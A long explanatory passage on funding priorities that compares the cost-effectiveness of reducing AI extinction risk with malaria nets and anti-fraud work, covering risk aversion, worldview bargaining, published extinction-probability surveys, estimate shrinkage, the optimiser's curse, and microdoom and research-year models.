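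In Duffy's own results, Scenario 3 falls from 88 DALYs averted per $1,000 to about minus 16. At this level of aversion, every project with a 45% chance of backfiring if it has any effect is worse than doing nothing. Scenario 4, which has only a 10% chance of backfiring, falls from 188 to about 2, while malaria nets barely change. A second method, which weights harms by their size instead of their rank, gives Scenario 4 a score of about 32, twice that of nets.

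These results treat a project as making a difference only if it prevents or causes a catastrophe. A donor could also count any change in the probability as a difference. When Duffy models this, Scenario 3 stays positive, at 25 to 63 depending on how much the donor dislikes uncertain probabilities. Other people are averse to terrible outcomes for the world, whoever causes them, which makes catastrophe work more attractive relative to the alternatives. Risk aversion therefore doesn't always favour work on present harms.

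Difference-making risk aversion is also hard to defend as a way of helping people. If 1,000 donors each face Duffy's opening choice and all choose the safer option, they save about 9,900 people. If they all gamble, and the gambles are independent, they should expect to save 12,000. The argument is less persuasive for extinction, because donors who try to prevent it are all trying to prevent the same event, so their outcomes aren't independent and don't average out.

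### Dividing a large budget

Large funders often divide their money for another reason. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds work under several worldviews because it finds each plausible and none clearly better than the rest. A worldview here is a set of moral and empirical assumptions, such as whether to favour measurable results or try to shape the long-term future. The policy does not come from a dislike of risk. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the funder's leaders, explained in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) that a company can go bankrupt, but a foundation suffers no special penalty for failing to do any good, so it can aim to be risk neutral.

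Averaging the worldviews' estimates instead, weighted by the chance that each is right, can give the whole budget to a worldview the funder thinks is probably wrong. Suppose a funder gives a 60% chance to a worldview that values only health work and a 40% chance to one that values only catastrophe work, with stakes a million times larger. Catastrophe work then gets the whole budget unless its returns fall enormously.

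Nash bargaining, a method that economists use to model fair agreements, avoids this. The funder raises each outlook's gain to the power of its probability, multiplies the results, and chooses the split with the largest product. If each gain rises in proportion to the money, the split here is 60/40. Making the second outlook's stakes another million times larger doesn't change the split, because it multiplies the product for every split by the same factor.

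Bargaining protects the budget from extreme claims, but it also makes the funder ignore information about the stakes. If the second outlook is right, the 60% spent on health did almost no good compared with what it could have done. Bargaining therefore appeals mainly to people who distrust very large estimates or don't think the two outlooks' units are comparable.

In May, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which uses several such methods to divide donations among health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk, including AI safety. Its model allocates an assumed $200 million in steps of $2 million and lowers its estimate of what each recipient can achieve with more money as that recipient's funding grows. Duffy's 2023 model did not make this adjustment. At launch, the newer model combined 14 worldviews, and Rethink Priorities gave 30% of the weight to five that exclude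 everything more than 100 years away. The fund has since paid out more than $700,000 in its first round, according to Nenadov Webster in *Cross-Cause Fund*.

The split depends heavily on judgment. In a discussion of the launch, one reader objected that 46% went to animal welfare despite the pace of AI progress. Marcus Davis, who leads Rethink Priorities, answered that the model already cut the value of all non-AI work by 40% to allow for upheaval from AI. He had chosen that figure after informally asking several people. Raising it to 90% would barely increase the share for AI, because diminishing returns and attitudes to risk also limit that share. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* also ranks views on animals, risk and the far future as at least as important as cost-effectiveness.

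Nick Laing, a reader, worried that the research team's backgrounds leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risk, which could bias hundreds of small choices. Davis disputed that description of the team and invited critics to challenge particular inputs, which Rethink Priorities publishes. How much specific projects can reduce extinction risk is an input that matters a great deal here, and Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* lists it among the model's uncertain assumptions.

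Coefficient Giving works on a much larger scale. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that the organization directed more than $1 billion in 2025, an increase of over 50%. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion, which it called a one-off surge. It also announced that year that it was "urgently scaling" its work on AI and biosecurity.

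Coefficient Giving chose the original $175 million because it expected that amount to roughly equalise GiveWell's minimum standard with its own for health grants. Dividing money between health and AI requires much more judgment, since the funder has no agreed unit for comparing the last dollar spent on each. Its decision to expand both shows that it takes both seriously and has a lot of money to spend, but it isn't evidence that a dollar does equal good in each.

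A funder that is confident in one worldview may still divide its money if its budget is large enough. If the value of an additional dollar is inversely proportional to total spending on a cause, the 12-fold lead in Lifland's table disappears once spending on AI risk has grown 12-fold, as long as the returns to health work haven't fallen too.

### A donor with $200

Diminishing returns give a small donor no reason to split a gift between the two. A $200 gift hardly changes what the next dollar achieves, so whichever option was better for the first dollar is still better for the last. Coefficient Giving accepts that smaller donors can sensibly concentrate on one area. Small donors can also consider how large funders have divided their money, and give everything to the side they think those funders have neglected.

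*How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* argues that a donor may reasonably split even a $200 gift to avoid risk or uncertain probabilities. Suppose two charities each have an independent 50% chance of success, and each does one unit of good per dollar if it succeeds. Giving all $200 to one charity yields a 50% chance of 200 units. Splitting the money evenly yields a 75% chance of at least 100 units and a 25% chance of 200.

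Both choices have an expected value of 100 units. If the donor's caution amounts to squaring those chances, the undivided gift is worth 0.25 × 200 = 50, and the divided one is worth 0.5625 × 100 + 0.0625 × 100 = 62.5. Dividing the money remains better even if the second charity does up to a third less good than the first.

This works because each charity has a good chance of succeeding when the other fails, so it is a poor argument for dividing $200 between malaria nets and catastrophe research. At the rate of the toy project that saves a life for $12,500, $100 has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction. Moving $100 from nets to that research adds almost nothing to the chance of doing some good, and halves the good the donor is nearly certain to do. A donor who wants above all to make a difference should give the whole $200 to nets.

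### From malaria nets to AI harms

All these comparisons are with health and animal programmes, so they apply to present AI harms only if somebody can reduce those harms about as cheaply.

The invented anti-fraud unit does too little good per dollar to justify a share of the money. It prevents $10 of losses per dollar for people who earn $50,000, which is equivalent to averting about 0.1 DALYs per $1,000 spent. In Duffy's model, malaria nets avert 190 times as much, and even Scenario 1, the weakest of her catastrophe projects, averts 130 times as much. The unit would have to prevent $1,300 of losses per dollar to match Scenario 1. A donor with difference-making risk aversion should still prefer the unit to any project that is worse than doing nothing. But even for that donor, Scenario 4 does 20 times as much good as the unit, at about 2 DALYs per $1,000.

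The gap would be much smaller if the unit protected very poor people. On the logarithmic scale, preventing $10 of losses per dollar for people who earn $500 a year is worth about 10 DALYs per $1,000. That is roughly half as good as nets in Duffy's model and close to Scenario 1. But people that poor have less money to steal, so preventing $10 of losses per dollar may be harder.

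## How likely extinction is, and how to use an uncertain probability

Published estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction range from well under 1% to 70%, partly because people disagree and partly because they are often answering different questions. Some forecast only extinction, while others include permanent loss of control or any disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. Some look three years ahead, while others set no time limit.

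### Surveys and forecasting panels

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One question, reprinted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports a mean of 14.4% for a version limited to the next 100 years.

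Another version of the question asked about the same outcome arising because humans can't control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10%. This is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Different researchers answered each version, and the wording probably influenced their answers.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. People at a Harvard event on AI risk answered nearly the same question, and their median before the event was about 50%. They had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the difference. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a newer survey of AI researchers, which found that more than half favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. That is a view about policy, which someone could hold whether they put the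 risk at 1% or 30%.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, collected forecasts from experts on particular dangers and from "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. It counted a fall in world population to below 5,000 as extinction. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives median forecasts for extinction from any cause by 2100 of 6% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%.

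The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now questions a regular panel of AI experts. The latest round of questions, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covers catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the experts' answers with the median forecast of four leading AI models.

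| Who answered | Date | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Panel of AI experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | 0.3%, 2% and 5% |
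| Four AI models | September 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | 0.47%, 6% and 12.3% |

Readers need to convert the last two rows before using them as extinction probabilities. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe on this scale by 2100 and experts gave 12%, so their extinction forecasts were about a fifth and a quarter of their catastrophe forecasts, respectively. If the same ratios hold for the 2026 panel, its 5% forecast implies roughly a 1% chance of extinction by 2100.

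The AI models' forecasts deserve some attention, because one model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. But a benchmark can score only questions that have been settled, so it provides little evidence of skill at forecasting as far ahead as 2050. The models' forecasts for 2050 also varied, from 1.5% to 7.5%.

If the risk is spread evenly over time, the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 is about 0.05% per decade, the tournament experts' 3% is about 0.4%, and the researchers' mean of 14.4% over a century is about 1.5%. Jones's 1% over roughly a decade is within this range but about 20 times the superforecasters' rate. Someone who expects the danger to come early would assign more of the total to the next ten years.

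### Individual opinions

Some prominent researchers give much higher numbers. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he says he isn't claiming precision and chose the figure because several basic debates about AI remain unresolved. He expects people's actions over the next two to ten years to determine the outcome.

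Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists Irving's estimate alongside one from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly puts the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because that figure is conditional, his overall estimate could be lower. For example, if he saw a 50% chance of regulation or a slowdown, and thought either would cut the risk to 10%, his overall estimate would be 40%.

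Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Anthropic's head of alignment science puts it at more than 10% within the next decade. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such a figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Shendruk also restates "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which cuts the period by more than half. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives no number but sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

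Definitions also change when people repeat estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute describes an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him as giving a 10% to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which people could survive.

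Each of these is the opinion of one person who knows the technology well. Together they aren't a representative sample of expert opinion, because a researcher who says 50% is more likely to make the news than one who says 0.5%.

### Rating present and catastrophic risks on one scale

Most of these surveys cover only catastrophe, but *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* had 272 experts rate fraud, discrimination and unemployment on the same scale as weapons and misaligned AI. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

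The study covers 24 risks. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was by 2030. They did this first for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and then for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These are the average chances of catastrophic harm for five of the risks:

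| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Even with mitigations, inequality and unemployment have an 11% chance of causing catastrophic harm, almost the same as dangerous capabilities. Every risk in the study stays at 5% or more, and only five stay above 10%. Fraud and discrimination are not among those five, so each falls between 5% and 10%.

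The experts' threshold for catastrophe was more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparably severe damage to things such as democracy or privacy. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the scale, experts were to rate a risk that could cause several kinds of harm by the most severe one. A risk could therefore count as catastrophic without killing anybody, so the ratings do not necessarily mean that lost jobs are nearly as serious as the most dangerous AI systems.

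The comments on discrimination show how that could happen. One expert thought it would be extremely difficult to keep the cost of biased decisions below $20 billion a year, even with mitigations. At that rate, losses would reach $100 billion in five years. Another expert gave discrimination a 70% chance of "substantial" harm, a 30% chance of "severe" harm, and therefore a 0% chance of catastrophe under business as usual.

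The top level covers harms of very different sizes. Using Coefficient Giving's conversion, a loss of $100 billion by people who earn $50,000 a year is as bad as about 20,000 deaths. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, or 400,000 times as many. If unemployment only just reaches the $100 billion threshold, an 11% chance of it has an expected harm equal to 2,200 deaths. Even if the loss were $10 trillion, the expected harm would equal 220,000 deaths, compared with 800,000 from a 0.01% chance of extinction.

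The tournament forecasters gave much lower probabilities for a much worse event. They put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing about 800 million people by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The panels also differ, as the Delphi experts specialise in AI risk. The researchers warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

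The study is useful for a funder who wants to know which dangers experts expect to become large soon, but its percentages can't be used as p in the formula. The researchers also didn't ask what the mitigations would cost or how well they would work, so the fall from 21.5% to 12% isn't an estimate of tractability.

### Whether to use these numbers at all

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't rely on any such estimate. Insurers can count past accidents, but there are no past cases of AI driving a species like ours extinct. Nobody has a theory of how AI and society will develop that would let them calculate the risk, as astronomers use physics to calculate an asteroid's path. That leaves personal judgment, and they think that expressing it as a number makes a guess look like a measurement.

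More data on today's AI wouldn't help much in estimating the risk of extinction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. Any trend line would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe current systems, not the future ones that people fear.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good record on ordinary questions doesn't prove skill at forecasting rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of independent disasters a 1% chance, and another gives each a 0.1% chance. If none of the disasters happens, the record favours the lower forecast by 20 to 1 only after about 330 forecasts.

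The usual reply is that a funding decision made without estimating a probability still implies one. A ministry that values a life at $14.2 million and turns down the toy catastrophe project acts as if the risk were below 0.0009%, or as if the money would do much less than the project's backers think. If the doubts make an estimate of 10% unjustifiable, they do the same to an estimate of 0.001%.

This reply works for a foundation with $1 million to give, because it has to choose something to fund. It works less well against Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to choose policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones. A ban on training large models burdens people who see no danger, and they can reasonably ask for more than a guess. A research grant imposes a far smaller burden, so a guess may be enough.

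A decision doesn't always require a single probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) recommends that policymakers also use tools for handling uncertainty that don't depend on probabilities. Another simple approach is to check whether the decision changes anywhere in the plausible range. If the toy case covers ten years, its break-even probability against the invented anti-fraud unit is 0.025%. Every estimate from the superforecasters' 0.05% per decade to Irving's 50% is higher, so the choice of estimate doesn't affect the ranking. Against health work at $4,500 per life, the break-even probability is 2.8%, and the estimates fall on both sides of it.

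### Averaging over the uncertainty

When the ranking does depend on p, an expected-value calculation should use the mean of its possible values. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 20%. The median is 0.1%, but the mean is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. If extinction would kill 8 billion people, the expected death toll is about 167 million, but a funder who used the median would put it at 8 million.

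A funder who has to decide now should use the mean of 2.1%, even though the risk in this example is probably only 0.1%. A homeowner buys fire insurance for the same reason, although the house probably won't burn down. If research could soon reveal which value is right, the funder would have a good reason to investigate before deciding.

Averaging the answers of different people is harder to justify. The mean in Grace and colleagues' survey, 16.2%, is more than three times the median because some researchers gave very high numbers. Using the mean makes sense only if those researchers deserve as much weight as everyone else. Some forecasters prefer a geometric mean, which reduces the influence of high outliers. For the tournament's 3% and 0.38%, the ordinary mean is 1.7% and the geometric mean is 1.1%, so the choice matters little. It matters much more when some people say 0.01% and others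 say 50%.

Using the mean of p can also mislead if money is less effective where the risk is higher. Suppose the elasticity is 0.01 if the risk is 0.1%, but only 0.001 if the risk is 20%, because the problem is then much harder to solve. Multiplying the average risk by the average elasticity makes spending look 6.6 times as effective as it is. The funder should multiply risk by elasticity within each case and then average the results.

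### Shrinking toward a sceptical starting point

Someone who hears a surprising estimate should usually move only part of the way toward it. How far depends on how reliable the estimate is and how confident they were before. When the possible values cover several powers of ten, the adjustment works best on a logarithmic scale:

**log(adjusted p) = w × log(estimate) + (1 − w) × log(starting point)**

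The weight w is a² ÷ (a² + b²), where a is the uncertainty in the starting point and b is the estimate's typical error, both measured in powers of ten.

Suppose a sceptic starts with a 0.1% probability of extinction, thinks that figure could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 either way, and then hears an expert say 10%. The table shows the sceptic's updated estimate under three views of the expert's reliability. The last column averages over the remaining uncertainty, with p capped at 100%.

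| Expert's typical error | Weight on the expert (w) | Adjusted central value | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factor of 3 | 0.81 | 4.3% | 6.9% |
| A factor of 10 | 0.50 | 1.0% | 3.6% |
| A factor of 100 | 0.20 | 0.25% | 1.9% |

Even an expert whose estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 100 leaves the sceptic with a mean of 1.9%, because the sceptic wasn't very sure of the starting point. A central value of 0.1% that could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 already has a mean of about 1.2%. If the sceptic instead thinks the 0.1% is typically wrong only by a factor of 3, hearing 10% from an expert who is typically wrong by a factor of 10 raises the mean to only about 0.4%.

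Two people who both call extinction unlikely can therefore disagree about its expected loss. Much depends on where they get their starting probability. Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 per century for all natural risks would be a very low starting probability, but it describes dangers like asteroids and volcanoes, which humanity has survived for a long time. Doubts about particular arguments, such as Thorstad's doubts about power-seeking, are a better reason to start low.

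### Correcting for the most impressive estimate

When a funder picks the project with the highest estimated value from many, it will usually do less good than estimated, even if nobody exaggerated. Every estimate contains some error, and the project that looks best is likely to be one that was overestimated. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

Suppose ten projects are equally good, but each estimate of the good done per dollar is typically wrong by a factor of 3. The highest estimate will usually be about 5 times too high. With 100 projects, it will be about 16 times too high. If the estimates are typically wrong by only 20%, as they might be after good trials, the highest of ten will be only about a third too high. Choosing the project with the highest estimate therefore exaggerates the value of work on catastrophic risk much more than the value of work whose effects people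 can measure.

If the toy catastrophe project was the best-looking of ten equal projects, its cost per life would rise from $12,500 to about $68,000. It would still be far more cost-effective than the anti-fraud unit, which costs $500,000 per life-equivalent, but much less cost-effective than malaria nets. Real projects differ in quality, so the best-looking one is probably better than average and a fivefold correction would be too harsh. Shrinking every estimate toward the average for its field before ranking them corrects for picking the best-looking project while still allowing for real differences in quality. A funder who has done that shouldn't apply the fivefold correction as well.

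### Ignoring very small probabilities

Some people refuse to act on probabilities below a certain threshold to avoid what philosophers call Pascal's mugging. In this thought experiment, a mugger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However unlikely the mugger is to keep the promise, a large enough reward makes handing over the wallet look worthwhile in expectation.

At a 1% risk of extinction, this objection fails. One percent is roughly an American's lifetime chance of dying in a road crash, and people accept seat belts, speed limits and airbags to reduce that risk. Even 0.05% per decade is far too high to ignore when everyone could die.

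The objection may come up again when assessing a single project. In the toy case, $100 million lowers the risk by one in a million, and the foundation's $1 million lowers it by one in a hundred million. A funder that ignores any chance smaller than one in a million would reject every $1 million grant but could accept a single $100 million programme, although both do the same good per dollar. If a thousand programmes of that size each cut the risk by one in a million, together they would cut it by 0.1 percentage points, which the funder would take seriously.

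A defender of the threshold might reply that small chances matter only when people face them repeatedly. On a ten-mile drive, the chance that a seat belt saves the driver's life is well below one in a million, but most people take thousands of trips. Donors to catastrophe research can't rely on repetition, because they are all trying to prevent the same event. But that matters mainly to people who are risk-averse about the difference they make.

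Weak evidence that a project helps is a better reason for caution. Suppose a project has a 1.5-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction and a 0.5-in-a-million chance of causing it, for a net benefit of one in a million. If the funder has underestimated the chance of harm by more than one in a million, the project does more harm than good. An error too small to matter in an estimate of the total risk can therefore change whether the project is worth funding. The funder needs good reasons to think the work reduces the risk on balance before relying on an estimate of how much.

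The number of lives at stake also affects how small a probability can be and still dominate the comparison. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, a $1 million project needs at least a 1-in-36-million chance of preventing extinction to match health work that saves a life for every $4,500. Projects with a smaller chance lose the comparison without any special rule against small probabilities. If 10²⁴ future lives count, a chance of about 1 in 5 × 10²¹ is enough. Almost any project with a positive expected effect would then beat health work, and a funder who finds that absurd has to reject either the population estimate or multiplying it by such small probabilities.

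## What an extra dollar or staff hour buys against catastrophe

Analysts assume a curve linking the size of the AI safety field to the risk of extinction, because no experiment can measure how much one more researcher reduces that risk. They then calculate how much one more person or dollar would lower the risk at the field's current size. Depending on the assumptions, estimates of the cost of saving the life of somebody now alive range from about $5 to about $100,000.

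### Microdooms per career

A simple model from 2023 measures the value of careers in microdooms. It assumes that the existential risk from AI is above 20%, that an ideal workforce of 100,000 people would remove 20 percentage points of it, and that returns are logarithmic. With n people at work,

**risk removed = 20 points × ln(n) ÷ ln(100,000)**

In the model, each doubling of the field lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by about 1.2 percentage points, and adding one person to a field of n people lowers it by roughly 20 ÷ (11.5 × n) points. The field has 350 people in the model, so one added career averts 49 microdooms, or a 49-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. If every existential catastrophe kills everyone, that saves about 390,000 lives in expectation.

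The field has grown since then. The latest count, from September 2025, found about 600 full-time technical workers and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Putting larger numbers into the same formula gives much smaller effects:

| People in the field | Risk removed so far | Microdooms one more career averts | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 10.2 points | 49 | 390,000 |
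| 1,100 | 12.2 points | 16 | 130,000 |
| 2,500 | 13.6 points | 7 | 56,000 |
| 10,000 | 16.0 points | 1.7 | 14,000 |

The true number today is probably above 1,100. The technical side was growing by 21% a year, and the count covers only organisations known for safety work, so it misses academics who do similar research under another name. It lists 10 technical staff at one university centre that had about 18. The count is too high elsewhere, since perhaps only a quarter of another centre's 25 people work on advanced AI.

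The shape of the curve is harder to defend than the headcount. It implies that the first 350 people removed half of the risk that 100,000 people could remove, and that going from one researcher to two reduced risk as much as going from 50,000 to 100,000 would. If the curve starts at today's 1,100 workers instead, with all 20 points of risk reduction still to come, the next career averts 40 microdooms rather than 16. No data favour starting the curve at one researcher or at 1,100.

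In a second version of the model, the 350 people together reduce the risk by 10 percentage points, or 286 microdooms each on average. A tenth of them do 90% of the good, so the median person averts only 31. These figures are for people already in the field. On the logarithmic curve, the average worker among 350 has done about six times as much as the next one will do, so dividing the field's total achievement by its headcount greatly overestimates the value of joining.

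If a career lasts 20 years and costs $100,000 a year, the rate 80,000 Hours uses for staff, then at 16 microdooms per career, saving a life costs about $16. The toy project's figure of $12,500 is nearly 800 times higher. The estimate here is lower because the risk is 20 times higher than in the toy case, the elasticity implied by the curve is almost nine times higher (0.087 instead of 0.01), and total spending is about a fifth as large ($2.2 billion instead of $10 billion).

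If the risk is 1% and the ideal workforce could remove half of it, the benefit is 40 times smaller. One additional career then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.4 in a million (0.4 microdooms), at about $630 per life saved. That is still cheaper than saving lives with malaria nets, but the estimate depends on a curve chosen for its simplicity.

### What a year of research is worth

The 2023 model leaves out the possibility that somebody equally good would have taken the job. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, allows for it. Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania who was choosing a career, set most inputs low on purpose to find a minimum value for the work:

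- The chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 0.75%.
- Each doubling of all the safety research done so far lowers that risk by 5% of itself.
- A student who graduates in 2029 works for 3.6 years before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives and ends the chance to contribute.
- Junior researchers produce less than average, so those years count as 1.7 full research-years, out of a total of about 15,000.
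- Only 30% of the contribution is additional, because somebody else would have done the rest.
- About 90 billion people are at stake, including future generations.
- GiveWell's charities save a life for $4,000.

With these inputs, Hazem's calculator values the career at $13.6 million in donations to GiveWell's charities. A donor would need to give about $5.1 million a year to match it. That is more than $13.6 million divided by 3.6 because Hazem also discounts the donations. If AGI soon ends poverty and malaria, a child saved by a net today might have survived a few years later anyway, and if AGI kills everyone, the net extended the child's life only a little. Allowing for both raises the cost of saving a life from $4,000 to about $5,400.

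Multiplying the inputs by hand gives only about half the published total. Adding 1.7 research-years to 15,000 lowers the risk by about 0.0008% of its original level, which works out to 1,700 lives and $6.7 million. The gap may be because the calculator gives each research-year an equal share of everything the field achieves, and so values a new researcher's work at the average return instead of the marginal one.

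Future generations account for most of the value. If only 8 billion people count, the $5.1 million a year falls to about $450,000. For a researcher who costs $100,000 a year, that is equivalent to saving a life for about $1,200.

In May, a member of Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, pointed out that the group had never given the 0.75% estimate Hazem attributed to it. Its 2022 estimate was 25%, and the AGI forecast that Hazem dated to January 2026 came from 2023. Hazem, who had used an AI model to find sources, couldn't say where the 0.75% came from and warned that other numbers were probably wrong too. Hazem now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The 0.75% is still a reasonable assumption because it lies between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the tournament experts' 3%. With a 25% risk, the same arithmetic gives about $170 million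 a year.

Another estimate, also from April 2026, works out how long a safety researcher has to work to save one life:

| | Pessimistic case | Central case |
|---|---|---|
| Years each person has left without a catastrophe | 40 | 60 |
| When extinction would happen | In 30 years | In 10 years |
| What the whole field achieves | A 1% chance of a 1% cut in risk | A 50% chance of a 5% cut in risk |
| Number of researchers | 10,000 | 2,500 |
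| Time they have | 20 years | 5 years |
| Years of life saved per year of work | About 40 | About 1 million |
| Work needed to save one life | One year | Five minutes |

The two cases differ by a factor of about 25,000. A factor of 250 comes from the assumed effect of the field, and neither case includes evidence for that assumption. The calculation also multiplies the cuts in risk by all the life at stake, which treats them as percentage points. If the central 5% instead means a twentieth of a 10% risk, the cut is half a percentage point and five minutes becomes 50. The calculation also divides the field's effect equally among the researchers, so it again measures the average contribution and overstates what the next person adds.

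At $100,000 per staff-year, and counting only people now alive, the estimates compare as follows:

| Estimate | Cost per life |
|---|---|
| April 2026 estimate, central case | $5 |
| 2023 microdoom model with 1,100 workers | $16 |
| Hazem's inputs | $1,200 |
| April 2026 estimate, pessimistic case | $100,000 |

All four figures are below the $500,000 per life-equivalent of the invented anti-fraud unit, and three are below the $4,500 of a typical GiveWell programme. But all four depend on the assumption that the work reduces the risk on average.

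### Measuring research instead of risk

Some analysts measure how much useful research a programme produces, to avoid guessing its effect on the risk of extinction. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, commissioned models that measure research in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is roughly the work that a research scientist of standard ability does in a year on adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resist deliberate attempts to break them. A year's work counts for more or less depending on the kind of researcher, their ability and the relevance of the topic. A programme's benefit is the number of QARYs it adds beyond what would have been produced without it.

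The results vary enormously. Atlas, a $9 million student programme, yields an estimated 4.7 quality-adjusted research-years (QARYs) per $1 million. A student group yields 140 per $1 million, a safety workshop at a large machine-learning conference 3,300, and a social event at the same conference 29,000. At the social event's rate, a research-year costs about $35, far less than it costs to hire a scientist. That figure assumes the $5,200 event led to 150 research-years that would otherwise not have happened, so it is only as reliable as the guess about how the event changed what its guests worked on.

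In the models, research done a year from now is also worth 20% less than research done today, because early work can shape a young field. At that rate, one research-year now is worth six in eight years' time, about when a third-year university student would finish a doctorate, so a funder who accepts the rate should support professionals over students. A funder who instead expects research to become 20% more valuable each year, as better AI systems become available to study, should support students, because a research-year today would be worth less than a quarter of one in eight years.

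QARYs are easier to check than microdooms, because a funder can find out within a few years whether students became researchers. They are useful for choosing between training programmes. But they don't count work by politicians or lobbyists, and a funder choosing between safety research and fraud prevention still has to estimate how much a research-year lowers the risk.

### Why AI safety has no GiveWell

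In Trazzi (2025), *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, a donor asked for estimates such as how much $10 million to a given organisation would reduce the risk of extinction by 2035. In the discussion that followed among people who fund and evaluate this work, Michael Dickens, an independent researcher, answered that nobody could produce such numbers with anything like GiveWell's rigour. He said rough estimates were possible, but the analyst would have to invent important inputs, readers would disagree about them, and small changes to them would greatly alter the results. He still thought people should make more of these estimates, because doing so forces them to quantify their beliefs.

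Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy and had previously worked at GiveWell, thought estimates would also go out of date too quickly. GiveWell relies on studies that can take eight years from start to publication. In AI safety, a line of research can go out of fashion within a few years, and a group that works with one political party may lose most of its influence after an election. She also thought few small donors would use the estimates.

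Other obstacles come from the people involved. Austin Chen of the funding platform Manifund said that opinions in such a close-knit field travel by word of mouth, that few people are good at this analysis, and that publishing criticism of colleagues takes a thick skin. Large funders have little reason to publish their own estimates, since they will get money anyway. Longview Philanthropy, which advises people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, does use cost-effectiveness estimates, but most donors and outside critics never see such estimates.

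Neel Nanda suggested the more modest approach of stating a set of assumptions and estimating what an extra million dollars would do if they were true. Two people who disagree could then see which assumption divides them, though the estimate wouldn't settle whether AI safety beats global health or anti-fraud work. By April 2026, Manifund had published one such analysis, covering only people who make YouTube videos about AI safety.

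### The first percentage point and the second

Returns fall as funding grows because funders usually take the best opportunities first. In Benjamin Todd's example, which covers existential risks from all causes, removing the first percentage point of risk might cost $10 billion, and removing the next might cost $100 billion or more. Removing one point saves 80 million lives in expectation, so the first point would cost $125 per life saved and the second at least $1,250.

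Both points are cheaper than malaria nets, the first by a factor of 36 and the second by a factor of less than four. The first corresponds to cutting the risk by 10 basis points per $1 billion, and the second to cutting it by at most 1. In Duffy's model, a project needs to cut the risk by about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion to be ten times as good as nets, so the second point falls short of that threshold.

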